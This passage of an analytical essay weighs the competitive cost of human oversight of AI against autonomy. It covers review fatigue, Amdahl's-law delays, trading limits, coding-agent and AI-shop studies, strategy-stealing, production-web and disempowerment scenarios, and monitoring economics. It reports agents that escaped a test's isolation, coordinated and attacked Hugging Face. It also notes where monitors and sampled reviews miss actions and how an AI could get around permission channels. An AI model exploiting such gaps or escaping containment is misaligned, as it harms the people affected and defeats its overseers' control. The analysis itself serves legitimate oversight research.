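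*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that oversight wears away the skills it requires, because people who rely on AI get less practice at the underlying work. It draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they are most needed. It is a position paper and has no new measurements of this effect, but a study of Polish colonoscopy clinics gives an idea of its possible size. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics started using AI in other examinations. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

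Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise partway through a plan. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits their account of fatigue, but it happened within single sessions. No one yet knows whether people would become better overseers after a year of practice.

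### Paying for oversight that works

Most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose require extra labour. They include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and a second reviewer for serious decisions. In the two-company example, an overseer who covers 50 AI workers adds 10% to unit cost. If breaks and practice take up a third of the overseer's time, each overseer can cover only 33 workers, and the increase is 15%. If two people also check everything independently, the increase is 30%. That is three times the original estimate but still far below the doubling that the example started with.

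A company also has to find out whether its overseers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the agent's output, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. One planted error per 200 checks would take up only 0.5% of reviewers' time. A reviewer who made 200 checks a day would face about 250 planted errors in a working year, enough to tell a detection rate of 14% from one of 50%. None of the published figures for robotaxis, high-risk systems or code review gives both a span of oversight and a detection rate measured this way, so we can't tell from them what effective oversight costs.

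People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Fifty ten-second approvals take a little over eight minutes, which is long enough to read a plan properly. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually leaves three or four sessions running and checks in when necessary, but goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews colleagues' code. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. But they may reject plans because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do.

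## The measured gain from letting AI act alone

A company that keeps people in charge of its AI has to pay their wages and wait for their decisions. If it limits the AI to giving advice, it also gives up the gain from letting the AI act alone. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that users of purely advisory systems will lose to users of systems that act.

The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed building "tool" AIs. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and displays the result, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

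Gwern's economic argument is partly about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit on how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If human approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, removing it makes the process 1 ÷ (1 − *h*) times as fast. If an AI works for 54 minutes and a person then takes six minutes to approve the result, dropping the approval makes the job 11% faster. The gain rises to more than double the speed if a better AI needs only 5.4 minutes and approval still takes six.

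That delay comes from human oversight, because an AI doing a narrow, set task would also have to wait. A company can make up for much of it by running other jobs in the meantime.

The essay's other main argument, about the autonomy premium itself, is that an AI that can choose its own data, tools and computations should learn more and reason better than one that can't. Gwern compares this with experiments in statistics, where a trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

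This shows which side has the advantage but not how large it is. Many of the essay's examples are choices that an AI makes inside a computer, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A company can let its AI make all of these choices and still require a person to approve every payment, so it could keep much of the gain while supervising the AI.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. According to LessWrong's summary, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a part, another test it and a third write the order, and services could even do AI research. Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents, but in a talk published by EA Global (2018) he said that in his picture agents are "not central, they are products".

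Gwern and Drexler could therefore both be right that agents are useful and still disagree about the penalty for doing without open-ended ones. The penalty depends on how much value remains once a company has automated every task it can specify. A company using only Drexler's services would give up a lot if most of the value comes from deciding which tasks to do and joining them together, but little if people can do that part quickly.

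### Limits in place of approval

High-frequency trading firms use programs that place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. If a program decides in a millisecond and a person takes a second to approve, each decision takes about a thousand times as long, and by then the price has usually moved. A firm that had a person approve each order would lose all its business. Gwern thinks a person would be a crippling disadvantage even if they accounted for only half of the decision time.

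Limits set in advance replaced human approval of each trade. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. People still decide how much a program may risk. The automated check takes so little time that the firm keeps nearly all of the gain from speed.

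The arrangement depends on the quality of the limits. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Commission later found that Knight's controls had not met the rule's requirements. Gwern points out that the few people involved in each decision may struggle to find a problem before losses mount.

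Trading is also unusually easy to limit, because a firm can express most of the danger in dollars and shares. An agent told to increase a company's sales could mislead customers or break into a competitor's computers without exceeding any spending limit. Knight also bore most of its own loss, and the prospect of bearing such a loss gives trading firms a strong reason to set limits carefully.

### Coding agents left to work

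Programmers now routinely let AI work unattended, usually for short periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, which end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. One in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

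The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them. But the duration of a turn is a poor measure of the value of the work, and a better model may finish sooner.

Users also delegate more as they gain experience. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Many still supervised Claude, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

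The best evidence of a gain in output comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released better models during those months, and people interrupt a better model less because it makes fewer mistakes, so the doubling should not be credited to the fall in interventions. A company that had kept approving every step would also have benefited from the new models.

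Later data suggest that people contribute a lot when they direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, each instruction led to about 16 actions, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution.

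More actions don't necessarily mean more finished work. Sessions met the study's strictest standard of success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice in the subject, and 28–33% of the time when the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the task, but other differences between users could still contribute to the gap, and Claude itself rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes. If the relationship is causal, a company that removed a knowledgeable person could lose about half of its fully successful sessions.

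These findings also suggest a limit to how much time removing people could save. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure that puts the wait for human input at around 80% of session time. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that wait would make a session about five times as fast. But people spend some of the wait deciding what they want, and an AI without that direction might finish sooner but produce the wrong thing. The June study excludes sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it provides no success rate for fully unattended work.

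### AI that runs a shop

Running a shop is a more direct test, because profit measures planning and execution together. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, and Anthropic judged Claude worse than a human manager in several ways. For example, Claude failed to accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

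Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase. Anthropic had switched to newer models, supplied better tools for tracking stock and customers, rewritten the instructions and added a second AI as chief executive. One of the most effective changes restricted the AI shopkeeper's freedom by making it follow procedures, including checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.

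The AI chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable despite the executive, and that part of the problem was that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots.

People stayed involved in running the business throughout. The AI shopkeeper had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. People also delivered goods and helped it when it ran into problems. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

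Andon Labs has since given AI managers more to run. In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco store with an AI manager that had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the AI hired employees but also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders, and that the founders thought a profit within three months unlikely. Willison (2026) writes that the AI at a Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and that the staff displayed its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

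These businesses were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each. Most importantly, there was no comparison with a similar shop where a human manager had the same AI as an adviser. Without one, the early losses can't establish that autonomy is unprofitable, and we can't tell how much of the later improvement came from autonomy.

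### Subtracting the damage

A company that lets AI act alone also has to pay for some of what goes wrong:

net gain from autonomy = extra output − cost of added safeguards − (chance of an incident × damage the company pays for)

The last two terms became much easier to see in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

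The number of agents matters because their mistakes may not be independent. A company might expect one failure among a thousand agents to do a thousandth of the possible damage, but here the agents recruited one another. They also exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person nearly five working weeks to read at ten seconds each, so human approval of each action was never realistic.

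OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the incident, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. If a company had half the market, its rivals had the other half, and both doubled their output every year, losing two weeks of growth would cut the company's share to 49.3%. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, and the incident doesn't account for the whole delay, because the company was also responding to signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

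OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Automated systems do most of the checking, and staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI also tightened the limits on what its agents can reach. Like the trading firms, it relied on limits and the power to intervene, and didn't return to approving each action.

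Liability is harder to estimate. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that figure can't be converted to a rate without the number of tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

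Suppose autonomy brings a company an extra $100 million a year, with a 5% yearly chance of an incident that does $4 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, twice the gain. If the company pays for a tenth of the damage, it still has an expected net gain of $80 million a year. It breaks even if it pays for half. The company's own net gain determines whether autonomy spreads, so that is the relevant figure for a selection argument. Whether society should want autonomy to spread depends on the full $200 million.

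### A clean measurement

To find out what removing people adds, researchers would have to give the same model the same work and vary only its freedom to act. They would also have to separate freedom to plan from freedom from checks. Four groups would be enough, with tasks assigned to them at random. The figures here are invented, with the most restricted group's output set at 100:

| | A person approves the work | Nobody approves the work |
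|---|---|---|
| AI does set tasks | 100 | 104 |
| AI pursues an open-ended goal | 125 | 130 |

A company that gives its AI an open-ended goal and keeps human approval produces 125, only about 4% less than its freest rival. The 30% difference in output between the most restricted AI and the freest one therefore overstates the gain from removing people. If the freest group also had a newer model, as in the second phase of Anthropic's shop, the apparent gain would be larger and an even worse measure of the effect of oversight.

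None of the shop trials or usage reports has this design. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands came closer, but it measured how many of the commands were blocked by people and by the classifier, not how much work got done. Chess allows a fairly clean comparison, because a person assisted by a program can play against a program alone. Gwern dates the turning point to around 2007, when assisted players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a bad move harms nobody outside the game.

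A trial in an ordinary business would also have to run long enough to include rare failures. If one unattended task in 10,000 causes a serious incident, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of including none. Most such trials would therefore measure the extra output from autonomy but not its largest drawback, the serious incidents.

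## Whether human-controlled AI must keep paying

Most of the competitive penalties measured so far come from checking an AI, restricting it or waiting for a person to decide. An owner with a fully aligned AI might avoid nearly all of them by telling it to compete exactly as an unaligned AI would, and to defer to people only on how to use what it gains. Rivals would then have no advantage in speed, price or freedom of action, so competition would no longer work against human control.

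Paul Christiano generalized this idea in his strategy-stealing assumption, which takes its name from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano applies the reasoning loosely to the competition for flexible influence, meaning money, computing power and anything else that serves almost any goal. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the humans could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each copying what it does. Together they should expect to end up with 99% of the influence.

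Christiano lists several ways the assumption can fail. The most obvious is that alignment may be hard, so the unaligned AI can think in ways that people can't get their own AI to copy. People also care about things other than their influence over the distant future. If the AI devotes everything to gaining influence and humans devote a tenth of their resources, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards that as a one-time loss, and a human majority might recover some of it by taxing savings. An agent that cares only about the future may also expand more ruthlessly, or accept more damage in the present to defend itself.

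The assumption starts from an alignment tax of zero. Under it, the owner also keeps the full autonomy premium, because the AI pursues open-ended goals, and the human-oversight cost is almost zero, because nobody approves the AI's actions. The assumption therefore counters the claim that owning the proceeds puts people at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that effective oversight carries only a small competitive penalty, since an owner who stops checking depends entirely on the alignment having worked.

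### Shulman's colonists

The researcher Carl Shulman tested the idea in 2012 on an extreme case in which two civilisations race to colonise the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the last accessible galaxies and create the happy lives afterwards.

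The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that these might add one part in a billion to the stored data, which is itself a small part of a probe's mass, and so might slow travel by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than random variation in the distances between stars.

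Shulman acknowledged that even this penalty would eventually be decisive in an endless universe. But the universe's expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before so small a disadvantage can accumulate. In a comment, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with the logic and noted that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control.

The Eudaimonians do so well because nobody has to live on the probes during the race, so they can put off supporting anyone until later. People on Earth need food and land throughout any contest between AI companies, so we can infer little about the first few decades from Shulman's figure of one trillionth.

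### Critch, Christiano and the production web

Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario, published in 2021, begins with companies that let AI take over management. The most automated ones close deals faster and negotiate more creatively, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can supply everything they need, from raw materials to electricity, without any company outside the web. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too important to daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans depend on.

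Christiano accepted that competition would push companies to automate, save and produce as efficiently as possible. But a company with aligned AI would do all of that too. He asked where such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and why its automated chief executive wouldn't discuss the problem with the board.

Critch answered that the board would already have told the chief executive to stop checking in. At first, regular meetings keep the chief executive's decisions close to what the board wants. The board then decides that the meetings are slowing the company down and cancels them, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cancelling meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement.

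Christiano thinks that chief executive was simply misaligned. An AI is misaligned in the most ordinary sense if it takes its owners' property, won't give it back when asked, and can be kept honest only by daily checks that slow it down.

In Critch's scenario, company boards are trying to avoid the cost of human oversight. Christiano's reply concerns the alignment tax, because he thinks the expensive part is building an AI that stays faithful without supervision. Both could be right, since a company with imperfect AI might need meetings where people oversee it, yet be unable to stay competitive while holding them.

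Whether it can afford them depends on how often it needs them and how fast its rivals grow. Suppose two companies start with equal shares of a market, and one of them stops growing for a full day at each board meeting:

| | Meetings every quarter | Meetings every week |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every year | 600 years to fall to a 1% share | 47 years |
| Output doubles every month | 50 years | 4 years |

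Critch's story therefore requires very fast growth, frequent board meetings, or both. It also requires the company to pause while the board meets, but an annual vote on how to spend the profits needn't cause any delay.

Critch's second argument is that companies whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also value something else, such as "humans having good relationships with their children". The second group's disadvantage is similar to the cost of supporting humans, because it comes from owners spending earnings that their competitors reinvest.

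Christiano replied that such selection is very slow. He imagined saving 95% of his income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, his share would fall by only about 31%, and the economy would have to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁹ for it to drop to a hundredth of its starting size.

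Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny but expected ruthless companies to gain a larger advantage early on. When Christiano asked where that advantage would come from, Critch suggested that the parts of each society that care most about production would cooperate with each other better than whole societies could. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would do worse than a manufacturer that sold them. Critch gave the example of two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less, but companies with aligned AI could make the same deal. The early advantage remained the least developed part of the argument.

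### Greenblatt's calculation

Kulveit and colleagues revived the dispute in 2025 by arguing that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied online that such alignment probably would be enough, provided it put AI at little competitive disadvantage. He argued that people who own capital would have AI representatives looking after their interests, and that shareholders don't usually vote to give up their own power.

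David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, called this a good objection and accepted that solving alignment might be enough. He thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate to avoid a destructive race. Aligned representatives might solve such problems easily, or the most sophisticated ones might race to make binding threats before their rivals did. Duvenaud wasn't certain which, and said it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

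Another participant defended the paper by imagining a contest between two groups. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same thing but insists that its humans stay in charge. Whichever group has more power survives. The participant predicted that Group A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt objected that in this contest even a tiny difference leads to total defeat. In his version, A and B are AI companies, and B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can seek power just as A's does while letting people decide how the resources are finally used. B then has almost a 50% chance of winning.

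If alignment isn't solved, B spends a month on it while A carries on. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in two of the six months of possible leads, or one third of cases. Greenblatt gave the month a 50% chance of success:

chance that humans keep control = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of the original chance. The delay reduces the chance from 1/2 to 1/3, and the risk that the alignment work fails reduces it further to 1/6. If the possible leads ran from −12 to +12 months, the delay alone would lower B's chance of winning only from 50% to 46%, and the risk of failure would account for most of the reduction.

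Greenblatt thought the crux was whether the alignment tax is perpetual or "a one time tax gets you somewhere". In his own model, much depends on the answer. The table below assumes that every new generation of AI needs another month of work, again with a 50% chance of success, and that nothing else changes the companies' leads.

| Generations that need a month's work | B still finishes first | Humans keep control |
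|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 24 |
| 3 | Never | Never |

B has a reasonable chance of finishing first if it incurs the penalty once, but no chance if it incurs it three times. With a range of 12 months on either side, B would still finish first 37.5% of the time after three penalties, but all three attempts at alignment would succeed in only one case in eight.

### Aligning each new generation

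The participant who proposed the contest between groups A and B expected the competitive penalty to recur even if people could easily make an AI do what they intended. A faithful AI might offer to build a successor that had a 90% chance of being aligned and would win the competition if it was. Many owners would accept, but if an owner accepted seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below one half.

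Critch had similarly described alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding nearly perfect alignment up to perfect. If each step preserves 99.99% of what people want, 10,000 steps preserve about 37% of it, and a million preserve practically nothing.

Greenblatt replied that alignment may correct itself, because an AI trying to keep humans in power would look for its own faults and those of its successors. If each step adds an error of 0.01% but removes half of the error already there, the total never exceeds 0.02%. Critch doubted that AI would correct itself in this way from a very wide range of starting points. Neither had measurements, and the size of that range largely determines whether human-controlled AI bears the competitive penalty only once.

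Checking whether a new model is aligned also adds to the alignment tax, even when the model is aligned. In a discussion of tests for sabotage by AI, Duvenaud described a laboratory that can be confident in its model only if it adds expensive safeguards, while competitors are about to release similar models anyway. He thinks good tests could reduce this cost by identifying the cheapest safeguards that work. But a laboratory would have to run the tests on each new model, so this part of the tax recurs unless a trusted AI can take over the testing.

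An AI's values may also drift. Greenblatt found this more plausible than the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, and thought that preventing it might require a substantial, long-lasting alignment tax. Shulman had argued that digital copies can resist mutation far better than animals can, because a machine can compare its copies and correct errors. This protects a fixed set of instructions, but an AI that learns from experience is designed to change, and a company that froze its AI to preserve its values might also stop it from improving.

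### Understanding enough to decide

Deferring to people on the final use of resources works only if they know what they have and what they want done with it. A commenter on Christiano's original post saw a basic tension between respecting a user's short-term wishes and succeeding in the long term. Christiano replied that an instruction such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" would be enough, and that the user needn't approve a business plan.

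Greenblatt took the same view when a critic argued that companies couldn't wait hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision. He was happy for AI to run the company, because what mattered to him was who ultimately got to spend the profits. Letting AI run the company removes most of the competitive penalty for human oversight. But the owners still need a way to tell whether they remain in control, and they may have no better source of information than the AI.

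People may also ignore good advice. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted the world's best economists. An AI that follows its owner's wishes doesn't necessarily make the owner wiser. Another commenter replied that people who do listen will keep their influence. If only 1% of people used AI advice well, humanity might lose 99% of its influence over the future, but this would be a one-time loss.

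That reply works better for investment than for agreements. If half the world's governments let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues, so some humans' failure to understand can keep harming the rest.

### The cost of keeping people alive

Human upkeep looks like a recurring penalty, since people need food every year. Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world output and expected that percentage to fall as AI made the economy larger. In a $130 trillion economy, 1% is about 45 cents per person per day, which would buy little more than staples. The commenter who had compared two companies with AI workers replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would cost closer to 100% of current output.

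Which figure applies matters less than whether upkeep grows along with the economy. Suppose two automated economies start at the same size and reinvest everything, except that one spends a fixed amount each year on people. As both grow, their relative size approaches

supporting economy ÷ rival economy = 1 − (yearly upkeep ÷ starting output)

A fixed upkeep therefore has the same effect as a one-off loss. It slows growth noticeably at first but becomes negligible as the economy grows. If spending on people instead rises in proportion to output, the penalty recurs. The last column is calculated for a rival assumed to grow at 20% a year.

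| Upkeep as a share of starting output | Eventual share if upkeep is a fixed amount | Years from 50% to 1% if upkeep keeps pace with output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 2,300 |
| 10% | 47.4% | 230 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 46 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 26 |

If AI made the economy ten times as large as today's before any rival stopped supporting people, keeping everyone at today's living standards would take 10% of output, and the economy that kept supporting people would end up with 47.4% of the total. If the rival stopped when AI output was only slightly larger than the cost of today's living standards, the economy that kept supporting people would end up with less than a tenth. Critch's concern about the early period therefore has some force, because the same standard of living takes the largest share of output before the economy has grown.

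Upkeep could also rise as fast as output because people need things that AI can't produce more of, such as land. Duvenaud compares humans to monkeys whose forest lies beside a rich human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives and own index funds. But as the city grows, companies bid more for the land and the government taxes it more, until the monkeys have to sell their forest and then go broke paying rent. Cheap food wouldn't help them if the price of land rose as fast as the economy. They could survive if the law protected their ownership and didn't tax the forest at its value to the city, so this part of the penalty depends on property rights as well as technology.

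### Some humans or most humans

Greenblatt's argument mainly supports the claim that some humans would stay in control. If wages end, only those who own capital or run governments will still have power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* examines the paper's claims about the economy, culture and the state one by one, and finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. It treats disempowerment through partly misaligned AI that doesn't seek power as a possibility worth considering.

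A company with three owners and an aligned AI could therefore be as competitive as any rival while almost everyone else lost their influence. One of Greenblatt's critics thought power might end up with one to three people. Greenblatt accepted that wages could disappear quickly and agreed that his argument shouldn't reassure the typical person.

The size of the penalty also depends on who keeps control. Supporting three owners takes almost no resources, while supporting eight billion people takes the amount implied by the upkeep table. Competition between human-controlled actors could then favour owners who share the least, even if none of them lost to an unaligned AI. Greenblatt thinks the people in control could support everyone else with a small part of their resources, and with a fixed upkeep of 1% they would give up only 0.3 percentage points of their eventual share. But they would have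 to be willing to do so, and if they weren't, everyone else would have no labour to withhold in protest.

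## Whether the penalty grows or shrinks as AI improves

If the competitive penalty returns with each generation of AI, its effect also depends on whether it gets larger or smaller each time. The main reason to expect growth is that AI gets faster and human reviewers don't. Suppose an AI does a task *k* times as fast as a person, and a human review takes a fraction *h* of the time the person would have needed for the whole task. Without review, the task takes 1 ÷ *k* of the person's time. With review, it takes 1 ÷ *k* + *h*. Dividing the first by the second gives

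speed with review ÷ speed without review = 1 ÷ (1 + *hk*)

This applies Amdahl's law to an AI whose speed keeps rising. In the table, the task would take a person ten hours and the review takes one hour, so *h* is 0.1.

| Speed of the AI (*k*) | Speed lost if the AI waits for review | Longest review that keeps the loss at 17% | Reviewers needed per AI worker if it doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
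| 2 | 17% | 60 minutes | 0.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 91% | 72 seconds | 10 |

To hold the loss steady, review time per task must fall by the same factor as the AI's speed rises. At *k* = 100, a reviewer would have 72 seconds to judge work that used to take ten hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for effective control: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A reviewer with only 72 seconds would probably approve the work without properly assessing it.

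The supervised company still benefits from faster AI. It finishes the task in 66 minutes at *k* = 100, compared with six hours at *k* = 2. But its rival finishes in six minutes, and no improvement in the AI can make the supervised company more than ten times as fast as a person.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) has a model with the same structure, in which AI agents do the routine parts of a project and people must think through the new parts. In the model, better AI reduces the human effort a project of a given size needs, but that effort still grows at least in proportion to the project's size. The paper's simulations show what follows from these assumptions, but don't test whether the assumptions are true. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law, from computer engineering, as a counterpoint. A company can use faster AI to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed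 job sooner.

### Ways around the bottleneck

The calculation assumes that the AI is idle during the review. If it starts another task instead, the company loses no output but has to hire enough reviewers to keep up. Suppose a person costs $50 an hour and the AI costs $10 an hour. At *k* = 2, the AI's work on the ten-hour task costs $50 and the review costs another $50. At *k* = 100, the AI's work costs $1 and the review still costs $50. The supervised company's cost goes from twice its rival's to 51 times its rival's, although the difference is $50 in both cases.

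How much customers notice the cost of review depends on what else they are paying for. If each job also needs $1,000 of materials, review adds 4.8% to the total cost at the lower speed and 5.0% at the higher one. Faster AI therefore greatly raises the penalty for a company that sells little besides AI labour, but hardly changes it for a builder who also has to buy materials.

A company could also review only a sample. At *k* = 100, checking 2% of tasks for an hour each brings the average loss back to 17%. Sampling works well against repeated faults. If reviewers recognise every bad action they see, a 2% sample has about an even chance of exposing an AI that has taken 35 bad actions. But a single disastrous action has a 98% chance of going unreviewed. The number of bad actions reviewers miss also grows with output, unless the AI's error rate falls as fast as its speed rises.

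Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much less human review a new AI model will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Reviewing goals instead of steps could save more. The same paper cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. At that rate, a job of 1,000 steps would need about 100 interventions, whereas a person could approve its plan once. If an hour spent on the plan covers work that would take a person 1,000 hours, *h* is 0.001 and the loss at *k* = 100 is 9% instead of 91%. The company then depends on the AI following the plan and on the danger being visible in it.

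If AI does the reviewing, *k* drops out of the calculation, because the monitor speeds up along with the agent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the agent, which would add 20% to computing costs however fast the agent runs.

The accuracy of monitoring remains uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model, the monitor, reviewed an agent's actions and tried to detect whether it was pursuing a task besides its assigned one. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. A company that keeps an old monitor may save money, but the monitor will probably catch less as the agents improve. Upgrading the monitor with every new agent could preserve its accuracy, but the company would have to keep paying for strong monitors.

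People can also fail to notice that they have fallen behind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this may begin long before anything visibly goes wrong. During that time, a company's spending on reviewers could stay level while they caught less and less.

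### Spending heavily on a few actions

The post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes keeping very expensive safeguards for the small share of actions that could cause a catastrophe. If ordinary actions all cost the same, and a share *q* of them gets treatment that costs *m* times as much, then

increase in total cost = *q* × (*m* − 1)

Spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions adds 9.9% to a company's computing costs. The company could spend the money on several rounds of checking, or on a separate model built for transparency and tested more thoroughly. Spending 100 times as much on every action would make its computing costs 100 times its rival's.

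This example assumes that the company can tell which actions are dangerous. Suppose a screening system flags every dangerous action but also 1% of the harmless ones. The expensive treatment then covers about 1.1% of actions, and total cost rises by 109% instead of 9.9%. To keep the increase below 20%, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in a thousand. If the system also misses a tenth of the dangerous actions, a tenth of the original risk remains, however much the company spends on the others.

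The post suggests two ways to find the actions that matter. Some are fairly obvious, such as developing frontier models or migrating a major company's database. A company can also arrange its work so that dangerous actions have to pass through a narrow channel, for example by giving a few trusted employees access to its bank account and making everyone else submit requests. Permissions then determine what the AI can do, so the company doesn't have to recognise the danger in each action. This approach fails if the AI gets around the channel or does harm through many small actions that need no permission.

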